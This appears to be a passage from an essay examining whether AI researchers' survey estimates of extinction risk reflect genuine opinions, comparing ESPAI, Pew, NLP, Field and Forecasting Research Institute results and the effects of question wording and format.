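But people with no opinion may still answer. The vision researcher who made up her 5% counts towards the 96%. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, people who weren't shown a "don't know" option answered 99.95% of the questions. Results from the other half of the sample, who were shown it, indicate that about 15% of those answers came from people who would have declined if offered the option. ESPAI's 4% of skipped questions is rather high by comparison, but we still can't infer from it how many respondents had no view.

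People seem more likely to skip a question when it takes more effort to answer. O'Donovan and colleagues asked their AI researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, and 542 of the 4,260 (13%) left the space blank. Typing a number such as 5 takes less effort than writing out a worry. AI Impacts also paid ESPAI respondents $50 for about 16 minutes' work, which may have made them feel obliged to answer.

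The "extremely bad" figure comes from the question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence, which had the most respondents and was the only one they couldn't skip. Everyone who saw it answered it, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the survey software requiring an answer to continue. Someone with no view therefore had to enter five percentages adding to 100 or abandon the survey.

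A few other ESPAI questions offered an option close to "no opinion". Respondents who rated how much concern various AI scenarios deserve could choose "I don't understand", and between 2 and 22 of about 1,350 did so for each scenario. For a set of questions about the traits of AI systems in 2043, between 2 and 18 of about 660 chose it. These small numbers show that the questions were clear, as we should expect, since AI Impacts had tested new questions in interviews with researchers. But a researcher who understands "human extinction" and has no idea how likely it is could not accurately choose "I don't understand".

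Grace's worst-case method also gives a limit on how much a proper no-opinion option could have changed the headline result. On the "extremely bad" question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%. So out of every 100 respondents, 42 were below 5%, 20 were between 5% and 10%, and 38 were at 10% or more. If 15 of the 100 had chosen the no-opinion option, the average rate in Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, the median would be the 43rd-lowest of the remaining 85 answers. That answer would still lie between 5% and 10% even if all 15 had come from the top of the range, or all from the bottom.

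Now suppose 38 had taken the no-opinion option, as with the estate tax. If they were the 38 least worried, only 4 of the remaining 62 would be below 5%, and the median would be at least 10%. If they were the 38 most worried, the median would be below 5%.

Neither extreme is likely. In the web experiment the balance of opinion hardly moved when the people without opinions dropped out, and ESPAI respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same median as everyone else, so the 5% would probably change little. It matters more whether the 5% represents 95 researchers in every 100 or only 62, and AI Impacts doesn't have that figure.

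### Surveys of experts that offered a way out

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Respondents could agree or disagree with each statement, strongly or weakly, or they could answer that they weren't well enough informed, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to say.

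One statement was that it is plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. These figures add up to 100%, so they cover only the people who took a side. They are better evidence of opinion than an ESPAI percentage, because everyone counted had three ways to avoid the question and still answered it. The comparison with ESPAI is limited because only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, about 5%, and because "plausible" doesn't specify a probability. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could reasonably agree or disagree.

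Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It offered "Not sure" as an answer to most of its forecasting questions, including how likely AI is to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. The option always came last, with a gap between it and the other answers. Pew left it off the questions about how concerned people are about particular problems, such as bias or job losses. This is defensible because people usually know whether they are worried even when they can't predict anything, though they can make up a worry on the spot just as they can a forecast.

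Pew Research Center asked AI experts whether AI is more likely to benefit or harm them personally, and let them say they were unsure. 76% expected benefit and 15% harm, so at most about 9% were unsure or gave no answer, which is the best figure for how many experts used that option. Among the American public, a third were unsure. This is the clearest sign that AI experts have views about AI more often than other people do. But experts use AI at work and know what it does for them, and their own prospects are a much easier subject than the fate of humanity, so the share would probably be higher than 9% for a question about extinction.

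The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of the field. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, and 23% chose the reverse. Because these figures add up to 100%, the AAAI either gave people no way to decline the choice or left out those who did. Either way, the published figures don't show how many had no preference.

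### In or out of the base

Anyone reporting a survey with a no-opinion option has to decide whether to include the people who chose it in the *base*, the group from which the percentages are calculated. Pew's question about personal benefit and harm shows how much this decision can change the percentages.

| | Benefit | Harm | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public, everyone asked | 24% | 43% | 33% |
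| US public, only those who took a side | 36% | 64% | left out |
| AI experts, everyone asked | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| AI experts, only those who took a side | 84% | 16% | left out |

The second row comes from dividing 24 and 43 by 67, the percentage of the public that took a side. A newspaper could truthfully report either that fewer than half of Americans expect AI to harm them or that nearly two-thirds of those with a view do. The choice of figure makes much less difference for the experts, because few of them were unsure.

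The second row also happens to match the NLP researchers' 36% and 64% exactly, so a reader who saw only those two numbers could not tell that almost all the researchers had a view while a third of the public had none.

The same applies to ESPAI's finding that 38% of researchers give "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of at least 10%. If 15% of respondents had chosen a no-opinion option, with the worried and the unworried choosing it at the same rate, the figure would still be 38% of those with a view but only 32% of everyone asked. Both figures would be correct, and a survey report should give both, along with the share who declined. A survey that leaves the option out in effect reports the share of those with a view as if it were the share of everyone asked.

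## Checking an answer against prior thought, knowledge, unprompted worries and conduct

AI Impacts ran its survey without a no-opinion option, but other facts about the respondents can reveal some of what that option would have shown, though each can mislead. Someone who had a view on existential risk before the survey had probably thought about the subject and come across some of the arguments. She might also bring it up if asked an open question about AI, and she might have done something about it.

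### How much thought respondents had given the subject

ESPAI asked people how much they had thought about "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines" and attached an example to each of the five answers, which AI Impacts lists in its FAQ. The example for "very little" was not being able to remember thinking about it, for "a little" that it had come up in conversation a few times, and for "a moderate amount" reading something about it now and again. The example for "a lot" was "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic", and for "a great deal" that it had been a particular interest.

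Given the example for "a lot", choosing that answer comes close to saying one has an opinion, so the question can serve as a rough filter afterwards. Anyone who chose one of the top two answers was claiming to have views already, though not necessarily about extinction, since a person can have firm views on how such machines would affect employment and none on whether they would kill anyone. Grace and colleagues report that 10.3% chose the highest answer, and that 7.6% did so on a similar question about when HLMI will arrive. They use these figures to argue that the future of AI was an ideological cause for only a small part of the sample. The figures don't show that most respondents had given the subject little thought, because they leave out everyone who answered "a lot" or "a moderate amount".

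On the extinction questions, the median was 9% among people who said they had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little or very little. Counting only the first group would almost double ESPAI's headline figure. But the two groups' opinions may differ only slightly, because answers bunch at 5% and 10%, and a median can jump from one to the other when only a few people answer differently. For example, the median on the question about losing control of AI was twice the median on the general extinction question, yet the share answering 10% or more was only four percentage points higher. Grace and her co-authors also warn that people may think a lot about the subject because it worries them, so we can't assume that everyone else would move to 9% after more thought.

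The figure among people who had thought little about the question was 5%. Katja Grace thinks this shows that the result is robust, since alarmed volunteers can't have produced it. A sceptic would see it as the number people improvise when they have no view.

Grace and the sceptic can both be right, because Grace is arguing about who took part and the sceptic about what respondents had in mind when they answered. A few conversations can be enough to form a rough opinion, so some people in this group probably had one. That is much harder to believe of those who couldn't remember thinking about the subject at all. They are the most likely of all respondents to have made up an answer, but the published results combine them with people who had talked about it a few times. Separate figures for the two, including the share of each who typed exactly 5, would do more to settle the argument than the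 combined median.

### Two tables that can't both be right

The appendix to the journal article also breaks down answers to the question about the long-run effects of HLMI by prior thought, and two of its tables conflict. In one, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot or a great deal gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of more than 10%. In the other, the median for people who had thought more was 5%, so no more than half of them can have answered above 10%.

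The figures for "extremely good" outcomes conflict as well. In the first table, 41% of the people who had thought more gave these outcomes a chance above 10%, so their median can't be higher than 10%, but the second table lists it as 15%. The first table also shows 68% of the 621 people who had thought little giving a chance above 10%, so their median should be above 10%, but the second table lists it as exactly 10%.

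The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the survey's overall result. It would mean that about 790 people who had thought a lot answered above 10%. So did about 211 of the 621 who had thought little (34%), for a total of about 1,000. But only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030 people, gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10%. That would leave only a few dozen such answers among the 970 respondents between these two groups, or roughly 3%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little and 71% of those who had thought a lot.

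Someone may have swapped the table's column headings. That would resolve the conflict over good outcomes, but 71% of the people who had thought little about the subject would still be above 10%, which is inconsistent with a median of 5%. ESPAI asked about prior thought twice, once about timing and once about social impacts, so the two tables may also group people by different questions, but that wouldn't fix the total. The January 2024 preprint doesn't help either, because it has the same percentages, group sizes and medians. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so anyone can recalculate the table. Until someone does, it is safest to ignore the table.

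The error affects Grace and her co-authors' argument that researchers wouldn't drop to minuscule probabilities after thinking about other rare events. They rely partly on the finding that those who had thought more gave higher numbers. The extinction medians of 9% and 5% still support this, but less strongly than 71% and 34%. The error also makes it unclear how many respondents claimed to have their own views, because the group sizes are the only published guide to this. About 40% of the sample did (1,113 of 2,778) if the headings are correct, or about 22% if they were swapped.

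### Grading how settled an opinion is

Pollsters learned decades ago that one question about prior thought isn't enough. In 1947 George Gallup proposed covering each issue in five steps, asking whether people were familiar with it, what they thought in their own words, which of several listed answers they would choose, why, and how strongly they felt. In 1981 the polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly and White developed a "mushiness" index to identify the issues and individuals with volatile answers. If two policies each had 60% support but the index showed that opinion on one was mushy, a politician would be unwise to count on that policy's majority.

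In *Attitude Constraint as a Function of Non-Affective Dimensions* (1982), Tom W. Smith tested whether measures of this sort separate opinions from nonattitudes. He used the 1982 General Social Survey, which asked Americans about abortion and the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women. It also asked how important each issue was to them, how much information they had about it and how likely they were to change their minds. Smith reasoned that people's answers on two related subjects should be linked if they hold real opinions, but not if they make up their answers on the spot.

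Smith measured the link on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). It was 0.43 to 0.48 among people who rated themselves low on none of the three measures, about 0.31 among those low on one, and roughly zero among those low on two, but 0.22 among those low on all three. Smith found this last result surprising and suspected a quirk of the data, or that some people tended to answer the same way whatever the question. The ratings still made a difference among college-educated people, where the link was 0.52 for those with high ratings and 0.28 for those with low ones, though each group had only about 60 members. So we can't assume that AI researchers have real opinions about extinction just because they are clever and well educated.

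One of the three measures, importance, misjudged opponents of the amendment and could misjudge AI researchers in the same way. Opponents tended to call the amendment unimportant, and Smith suspected they meant that the country didn't need it. Their other answers gave no sign that they were uninformed or apathetic. A researcher who has argued for years that extinction scenarios are fantasy would probably also call the issue unimportant, and an index based on importance would group her with people who have never thought about it. Asking how likely she is to change her mind would classify her correctly.

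Smith's method doesn't need a second survey wave and could work on the existing ESPAI answers. About half the respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserve, including one in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, and nearly all of them also gave a probability of extinction. If the people who had thought little about the subject had real opinions, their ratings of concern should rise with their probabilities about as steeply as they do among people who had thought a lot. Comparing two probabilities from the same person would be a weaker check, because someone who habitually answers 5% might do so both times.

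### Whether researchers know the arguments

Freeder and colleagues found that Americans' knowledge of a specific political issue predicted stable opinions far better than their general knowledge did. Severin Field's 2025 paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* comes nearest to testing specific knowledge among AI researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. He asked how familiar they were with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

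One of the safety ideas was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. This idea is central to the argument that an AI could become dangerous without anyone designing it to be. The table shows the results for the safety ideas.

| Idea | Know it well or fairly well | Know a little | Have only heard of it, or never heard of it |
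|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem (making AI systems reliably pursue human values) | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than the supervisors) | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 16% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (building AI to pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser) | 8% | 15% | 77% |

Field found that 21% of researchers knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, though the abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. Researchers have gaps outside safety too, as about 41% had either never heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool of statistical modelling, or had only heard of them. Not knowing a technical term is therefore weak evidence that someone is out of touch with the subject.

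People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreeing that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The link is modest and accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23 squared). Among those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

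Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. But it could just as well be that worried people seek out the literature and unworried people see no reason to. The sample makes this hard to settle, because most of its safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship that Field attended. They numbered ten at most, but they knew the vocabulary and strongly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated, so they probably account for some of the correlation between familiarity and concern. The correlation among the academics alone would be more informative.

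Field also tried to change respondents' minds by giving each of them one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. He asked for their views before and after. Opinions barely changed, which he takes as a sign that people hold robust and coherent worldviews. People without opinions should be the easiest to persuade, so the result is weak evidence that the opinions are real. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and a study of that size would detect only a very large shift.

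In the same survey, beliefs clustered as we'd expect of real opinions. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. Other answers fit together less well, since 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those shares add up to 119%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes caused by less advanced AI, or they may have judged each statement as it came and found both reasonable.

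A researcher can hold an idea without knowing its name. In Field's sample, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, though 63% barely knew the term. Asking whether people know the terms therefore misses some who have thought about the argument, and because respondents rate themselves, it also counts some who haven't. It would be better to ask people for the strongest argument on each side, in a sentence or two, and have coders judge whether they knew one. Someone who can explain why others worry and why she doesn't has an opinion, whatever probability she gives for existential catastrophe.

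### Worries that nobody suggested

O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI's request for probabilities doesn't let researchers frame risks in their own way. In June and July 2024 they asked people who had posted papers on AI or its applications an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some in two or three. They put only 3.4% under existential risk. The largest category was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people will use it.

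Some answers in neighbouring categories could also concern existential risk. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, the development of superintelligent or sentient systems for 2.0%, and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Counting these three and the existential risk category together gives between 4% and about 10%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one. That is still far below the 38% to 51% of ESPAI respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something as bad.

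The two surveys differ so much mainly because one asked an open question and the other a closed one. A closed question supplies the subject, so people may be thinking about it for the first time when they answer. Anyone who brings up extinction in response to an open question almost certainly had it in mind already. Mentioning it is therefore good evidence of an opinion, but not mentioning it is poor evidence of having none, especially when people may name only one worry.

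Other answers to the same survey show how much an open question can miss. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms, they most often ticked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Yet on the open question, where they could name only one worry, 4.0% of answers concerned privacy, 1.2% security, 1.1% training data and 0.9% fraud. Most of the researchers who ticked cybercrime must have written about something else. The list may have given a few of them a worry they didn't have before, but it would be wrong to conclude that the 98% who didn't write about security or fraud have no opinion about crime.

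A researcher could likewise put the risk of extinction at 10% and still write "misinformation", because misinformation is already happening and she sees it every day. ESPAI's list of 11 scenarios is consistent with this. The spread of false information came top, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, but more than 30% said the same of each of the others.

The open question is even worse at finding people who have considered extinction and dismissed it, since nobody names a danger they don't believe in as their greatest worry. One researcher mentioned it anyway, writing "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" before complaining about what people will do with much simpler systems. This is a fairly clear, unprompted opinion about existential risk, but the results list it as an example of worry about malicious use. Anyone looking for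 nonattitudes should recount the answers to include every mention of existential risk, whether the writer fears it or dismisses it. Some of the 5.1% of answers about hype would probably qualify.

The worries people volunteered fit their other beliefs. Among researchers who think artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 5% wrote about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't. The second group was more likely to worry about hype (10% compared with 2%).

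In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace criticises the survey for its 4% response rate, against 15% for ESPAI, and for excluding about 20% of completed surveys. She also objects that the team doesn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. Her figures for the response rate and exclusions are about right. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 5,318 finished, and the analysis covers 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. The team kept only completed surveys in which the person had also ticked "yes" on the consent form. That is a reasonable rule, though a fifth is a large share of completed surveys to exclude.

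The response rate was 4%, so the true share who would name existential risk could be well above or below 3.4%, depending on who chose to answer. The team offered no payment and concedes that respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. A higher response rate would give a better estimate of how many researchers consider extinction their greatest worry, but not of how many have an opinion about it. To measure that, a survey would have to let people list several worries and ask this open question before any closed question mentioned extinction.

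### Signing, resigning and changing subject

In May 2023 many of the best-known people in AI signed a public statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as Field recounts. Signatories had time to read the statement and could easily have ignored it, so a signature is better evidence of an opinion than a number typed into a survey. But signing takes only a minute, and some people may have signed because colleagues did or because they liked being listed with well-known names. A signature is also weak evidence of how likely the signer thinks extinction is, because someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both want reducing it to be a global priority.

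Signatures also can't show how common an opinion is. If 500 researchers in a field of 20,000 sign a statement, at least 2.5% of the field probably has a view on the subject. The other 97.5% includes people who disagree, who agree but never sign anything, who never heard of the statement, and who have never thought about the matter. Organisers tend to approach researchers they know or expect to be sympathetic, so even a long list may come from one part of the field.

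Resigning is a greater sacrifice, so it is more convincing evidence of a real opinion. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. His view was clearly not a nonattitude. But he was 75, and most of the people who might share his concern have mortgages, visas or students to think about. Others stay because they are worried and think they can do more good inside a company than outside it. Although a resignation can show that one person has an opinion, staying reveals almost nothing about what a person thinks.

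Changing research topic is also ambiguous evidence of a researcher's opinions. A vision researcher who moves into AI safety may have become convinced that the danger is real, or may have noticed where the grants and jobs are. Staying in the same field is just as ambiguous. In ESPAI, 54% of respondents said that the problem of advanced AI giving you exactly what you ask for, and not what you want, is very important or among the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and a researcher who takes that view can consistently keep working on image classifiers. Counting the researchers who work on AI risk would therefore give a poor estimate of how many have opinions about it.

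Refusing to take a survey can also reflect a real opinion. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take ESPAI a link for explaining why. Of the 12 who used it, two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. A few others, by contrast, wrote to make sure that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. Twelve people are too few to estimate how common such views are, but their responses show that the survey data leaves out some people with firm opinions.

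Judging by conduct also tends to miss researchers who have concluded that the risk is negligible, which can badly distort an estimate. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 40 are convinced that the risk is below 1%, 20 are convinced that it is 20%, and 40 have no view but say 5%. Half of the worried 20 have signed a public statement or resigned, and nobody else has done anything. If we count only those ten, we get a median of 20%, but the median among all 60 researchers with real opinions is below 1%.

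Surveys can reduce this bias by asking about things that both worried and unworried researchers do. A researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary may well have argued about it over lunch, reviewed a paper on it, covered it in a lecture or turned down an invitation to sign something. Asking whether she has done any of these in the past year would identify both her and her worried colleagues as having engaged with the subject, and she would find this easier to answer accurately than how much she has thought about it.

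## Changing the wording and the way a probability is asked for

A researcher can argue about AI risk every week and still have no settled idea how large it is. One way to find out is to change the question in a way that shouldn't affect her answer. If she thinks AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity, she should say so whether the questionnaire uses "go extinct" or "be wiped out", and whether she types a percentage or completes the phrase "1 in ...". If her answer depends on such details, the questionnaire partly determined it.

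### What comparing two versions can show

A split-ballot experiment gives information about groups. Suppose 30% of the people who see version A put the risk at 10% or more, and 40% of those who see version B do. Then at least 10 in every 100 people would have answered differently if they had seen the other version. The true number could be much higher, because version B may have raised some people's estimates and lowered others'. As with Schuman and Presser's floaters, nobody can tell which people would have changed their answers.

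If the two groups agree, we learn less, because people without opinions can also give consistent answers. For example, 100 researchers who have never considered the matter might type whatever number occurs to them for something that sounds unlikely. If 30 of them type 1, 35 type 5, and 35 type 10 or more, whatever the wording or the year, the median will always be 5%.

A change in wording can also shift many answers without moving the median much. On ESPAI's "extremely bad" question, about 42 of every 100 respondents answered below 5% and 38 answered 10% or more. A new wording could push another seven people below 5%, or another eleven up to 10%, and the median would still be between 5% and 10%, so it is better to compare the whole spread of answers.

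### Rewording the extinction questions

ESPAI's three extinction questions had medians of 5%, 10% and 5%, but they are not paraphrases of one another. One names a cause (losing control of AI) and another sets a limit of 100 years. They can instead be used to check whether answers are consistent, because the risk within 100 years can't be higher than the risk at any time, and the risk from losing control can't be higher than the risk from AI of every kind.

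On the general question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 41% when the question covered only the next 100 years. With groups of this size, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred surveys. Some respondents must therefore have read the question and taken the time limit into account, which people typing 5 to reach the next page would not do. The loss-of-control question doesn't provide the same evidence. On that question, 51% gave at least 10%, four points more than on the general question, but chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

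The same figures are relevant to Tim van Erven's complaint in Scientific American that the survey doesn't specify how extinction would happen. If vagueness were inflating the estimates, naming a cause should have lowered them, but it didn't.

The difference is much bigger between these questions and the "extremely bad" one. The mean answer was 16.2% on the general extinction question but only 9% on the "extremely bad" question, even though that question asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which ought to make disaster more likely. The format may explain the difference, because respondents dividing 100% among five outcomes must leave room for the other four, while those giving a single number needn't think about the alternatives. Some respondents may also have classed permanent disempowerment as merely "bad". The median was 5% on both questions, so comparing only medians would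 hide the difference.

Not every change had an effect. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half the respondents an extra example of such research, about bias in AI. The example made no difference to the answers, and 70% wanted more priority for safety research. That suggests researchers' views are steadier on whether the field should do more about risk than on how large the risk is, though one extra example is a weak test.

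AI Impacts has also collected data that could test Thomas Dietterich's charge that the questionnaire creates the concern it measures. It asked a random half of the respondents to rate 11 worrying scenarios before they reached the final extinction question. If they gave higher probabilities of extinction than the other half, the questionnaire must have created some of their concern. Anyone could check this in the published answers.

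### Asking for dates in two ways

Researchers' forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones depend heavily on how AI Impacts asks for them. Its survey asked about the same belief in two ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

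Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years among people who supplied the years, and after 34 years among people who supplied the probabilities. A similar gap appeared in 2016 and 2022. The table gives the median raw answers for 2023, from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), and also covers a question about when machines will be able to do every occupation, which AI Impacts asked other respondents.

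| What respondents supplied | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 40 years, and only a 10% chance that they could do every job within 50. When the respondents' probability curves are averaged, they reach 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of about 70 years. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

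Grace and her co-authors don't know why. They point out that only the tasks question told people to assume science continues without major disruption. People who got the occupations question had also just thought about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. That would fit Zaller and Feldman's theory, because they would still have the hardest job to automate in mind when estimating a date for all jobs. Adamczewski says purists might call expert opinion on these dates "undefined or unstable".

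A researcher who vaguely expects HLMI in 20 to 40 years could give either format's answer without contradicting herself. It is harder to imagine a useful opinion that fits both 2047 and 2116, the dates from the tasks and occupations questions. But those questions differed in several ways at once, so the gap doesn't show that a trivial change of wording moved anyone's forecast by 70 years.

Forecasts that depend on the format can still show a trend. In 2022 the combined forecast for HLMI was 37 years, and in 2023 the forecasts from both formats were shorter. If the format distorts answers by about the same amount every year, changes between years can be real even when no single date is reliable.

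AI Impacts also found contradictions within individual people's answers, which a split ballot can't reveal. A milestone can't be less likely to arrive within 20 years than within 10, but 206 people gave probabilities that fell as the period got longer, and Grace's team discarded 555 of their answers. Those people were about 7% of everyone who answered the timing questions, or around 15% if only the half who typed probabilities could make this mistake. Some had probably misread the question. For 67 of them, the team also discarded other answers in which the three figures added up to exactly 100, as though they were dividing 100% among three periods. People who misread the question may still have an opinion, though someone with a date firmly in mind might have noticed that the numbers looked wrong.

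The extinction medians look steadier than the dates, but AI Impacts has never tested the extinction question in the same way, since it has always asked for a percentage.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, changed the format in which it asked for probabilities. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and his colleagues also put similar questions to 912 American college graduates to learn how ordinary people would answer. They published the results in their 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*.

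When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These public medians fell between the superforecasters' (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%). Karger joked to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that his team could have asked random people on the internet.

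The researchers then went back to the same graduates and showed them ten events with known odds, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time they filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

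The estimate for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and 1 in 15 million amounts to about 530. Nobody who had a number in mind beforehand could accept both estimates. Treating the answers as an imprecise probability doesn't solve the problem, because a range from 1 in 15 million to 5% rules out almost nothing.

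However, the same people answered twice, so the experiment wasn't a split ballot. The second time, the researchers replaced percentages with "1 in X" and added the examples, and asking again may have hinted that the first answer was wrong. No control group answered a second time in percentages, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

A follow-up suggests that the examples influenced people's answers. Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list, and several people then chose the lowest number that remained. They seem to have treated the list as a scale and put extinction at the bottom, whatever number was there. Karger suggests that these people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, they hold the opinion that extinction is extremely unlikely but have no specific probability in mind.

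Percentages can mislead in the other direction. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction and put the chance at perhaps 15%. She thought things would probably be fine. Readers may take 15% to mean that if they are thinking of elections, but not if they are thinking of plane crashes.

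### Grace's replies

Katja Grace discusses this experiment in AI Impacts' FAQ and gives several reasons to doubt that ESPAI respondents who say 5% mean a minuscule probability. One is that a person whose real guess was 0.0001% would type 0 or 1. That is true of anyone who has a real guess, but Karger's graduates also typed 5, and when they saw the list they gave a figure hundreds of thousands of times smaller. They probably had no particular probability in mind to round up to 5%, and in that case Grace's argument doesn't apply to them.

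Grace also asks what the larger answers could mean. If 5% stands for less than 1%, does 10% stand for less than 2%, and what does 50% stand for? She finds it strange that the many people who gave high answers should all be confused, and equally strange that many answers above 10% should be real but few around 5%. This is a good argument against the idea that researchers use percentages as a code for tiny numbers. It is a weaker argument against the idea that the people in the middle improvised, because a survey can include some people who firmly believe 50%, some who firmly believe zero, and many in between who typed 5 because it sounded modest.

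Grace also relies on the finding that people who have thought more about AI risk, and so have probably come across other rare events, don't give lower probabilities than everyone else. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Worried people think more about the subject, and people who follow the debate will have heard others' estimates, nearly always in percentages. Knowing that lightning rarely kills anyone is also different from seeing the odds of that beside the answer box.

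Her remaining points are that researchers have seen the effect only once, as far as she knows, and that the lower numbers may be no more reliable than the higher ones. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) strongly support the second point in *Probing the Improbable*. They argue that an expert who calculates a tiny probability is giving the probability assuming their argument is sound. Suppose a researcher's reasoning leads to a risk of 1 in 15 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is 150 times the original figure. Few people could defend 1 in 15 million for something as poorly understood as AI, so the list of lightning strikes and presidents may well have moved the graduates further from the truth.

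But this doesn't help show that the 5% was an opinion. If both numbers change when the format does, it doesn't matter here which is closer to the truth.

Grace can't yet say whether AI researchers would behave like the graduates. She and her co-authors suggest that quantitative training and knowledge of the subject would make them less susceptible. In the comments under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute similarly argued that the tournament's experts mostly had considered views already, so the format would matter less. That is plausible for people who signed up to spend months forecasting catastrophes, but whether ESPAI respondents have considered views is what we are trying to find out. Even if researchers were a thousand times less susceptible than the graduates, their median would fall from 5% to about 1 in 15,000.

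### Later work on small probabilities

Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explain that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once asked to think about them. If so, asking about extinction may itself raise the estimate. They planned to test whether top forecasters could give consistent estimates for very rare events, and to try asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

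Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a large experiment led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was under way by September 2024. Some ways of asking had produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but the team had data from only a few hundred people. The institute had not yet given its list of rare events to superforecasters or experts.

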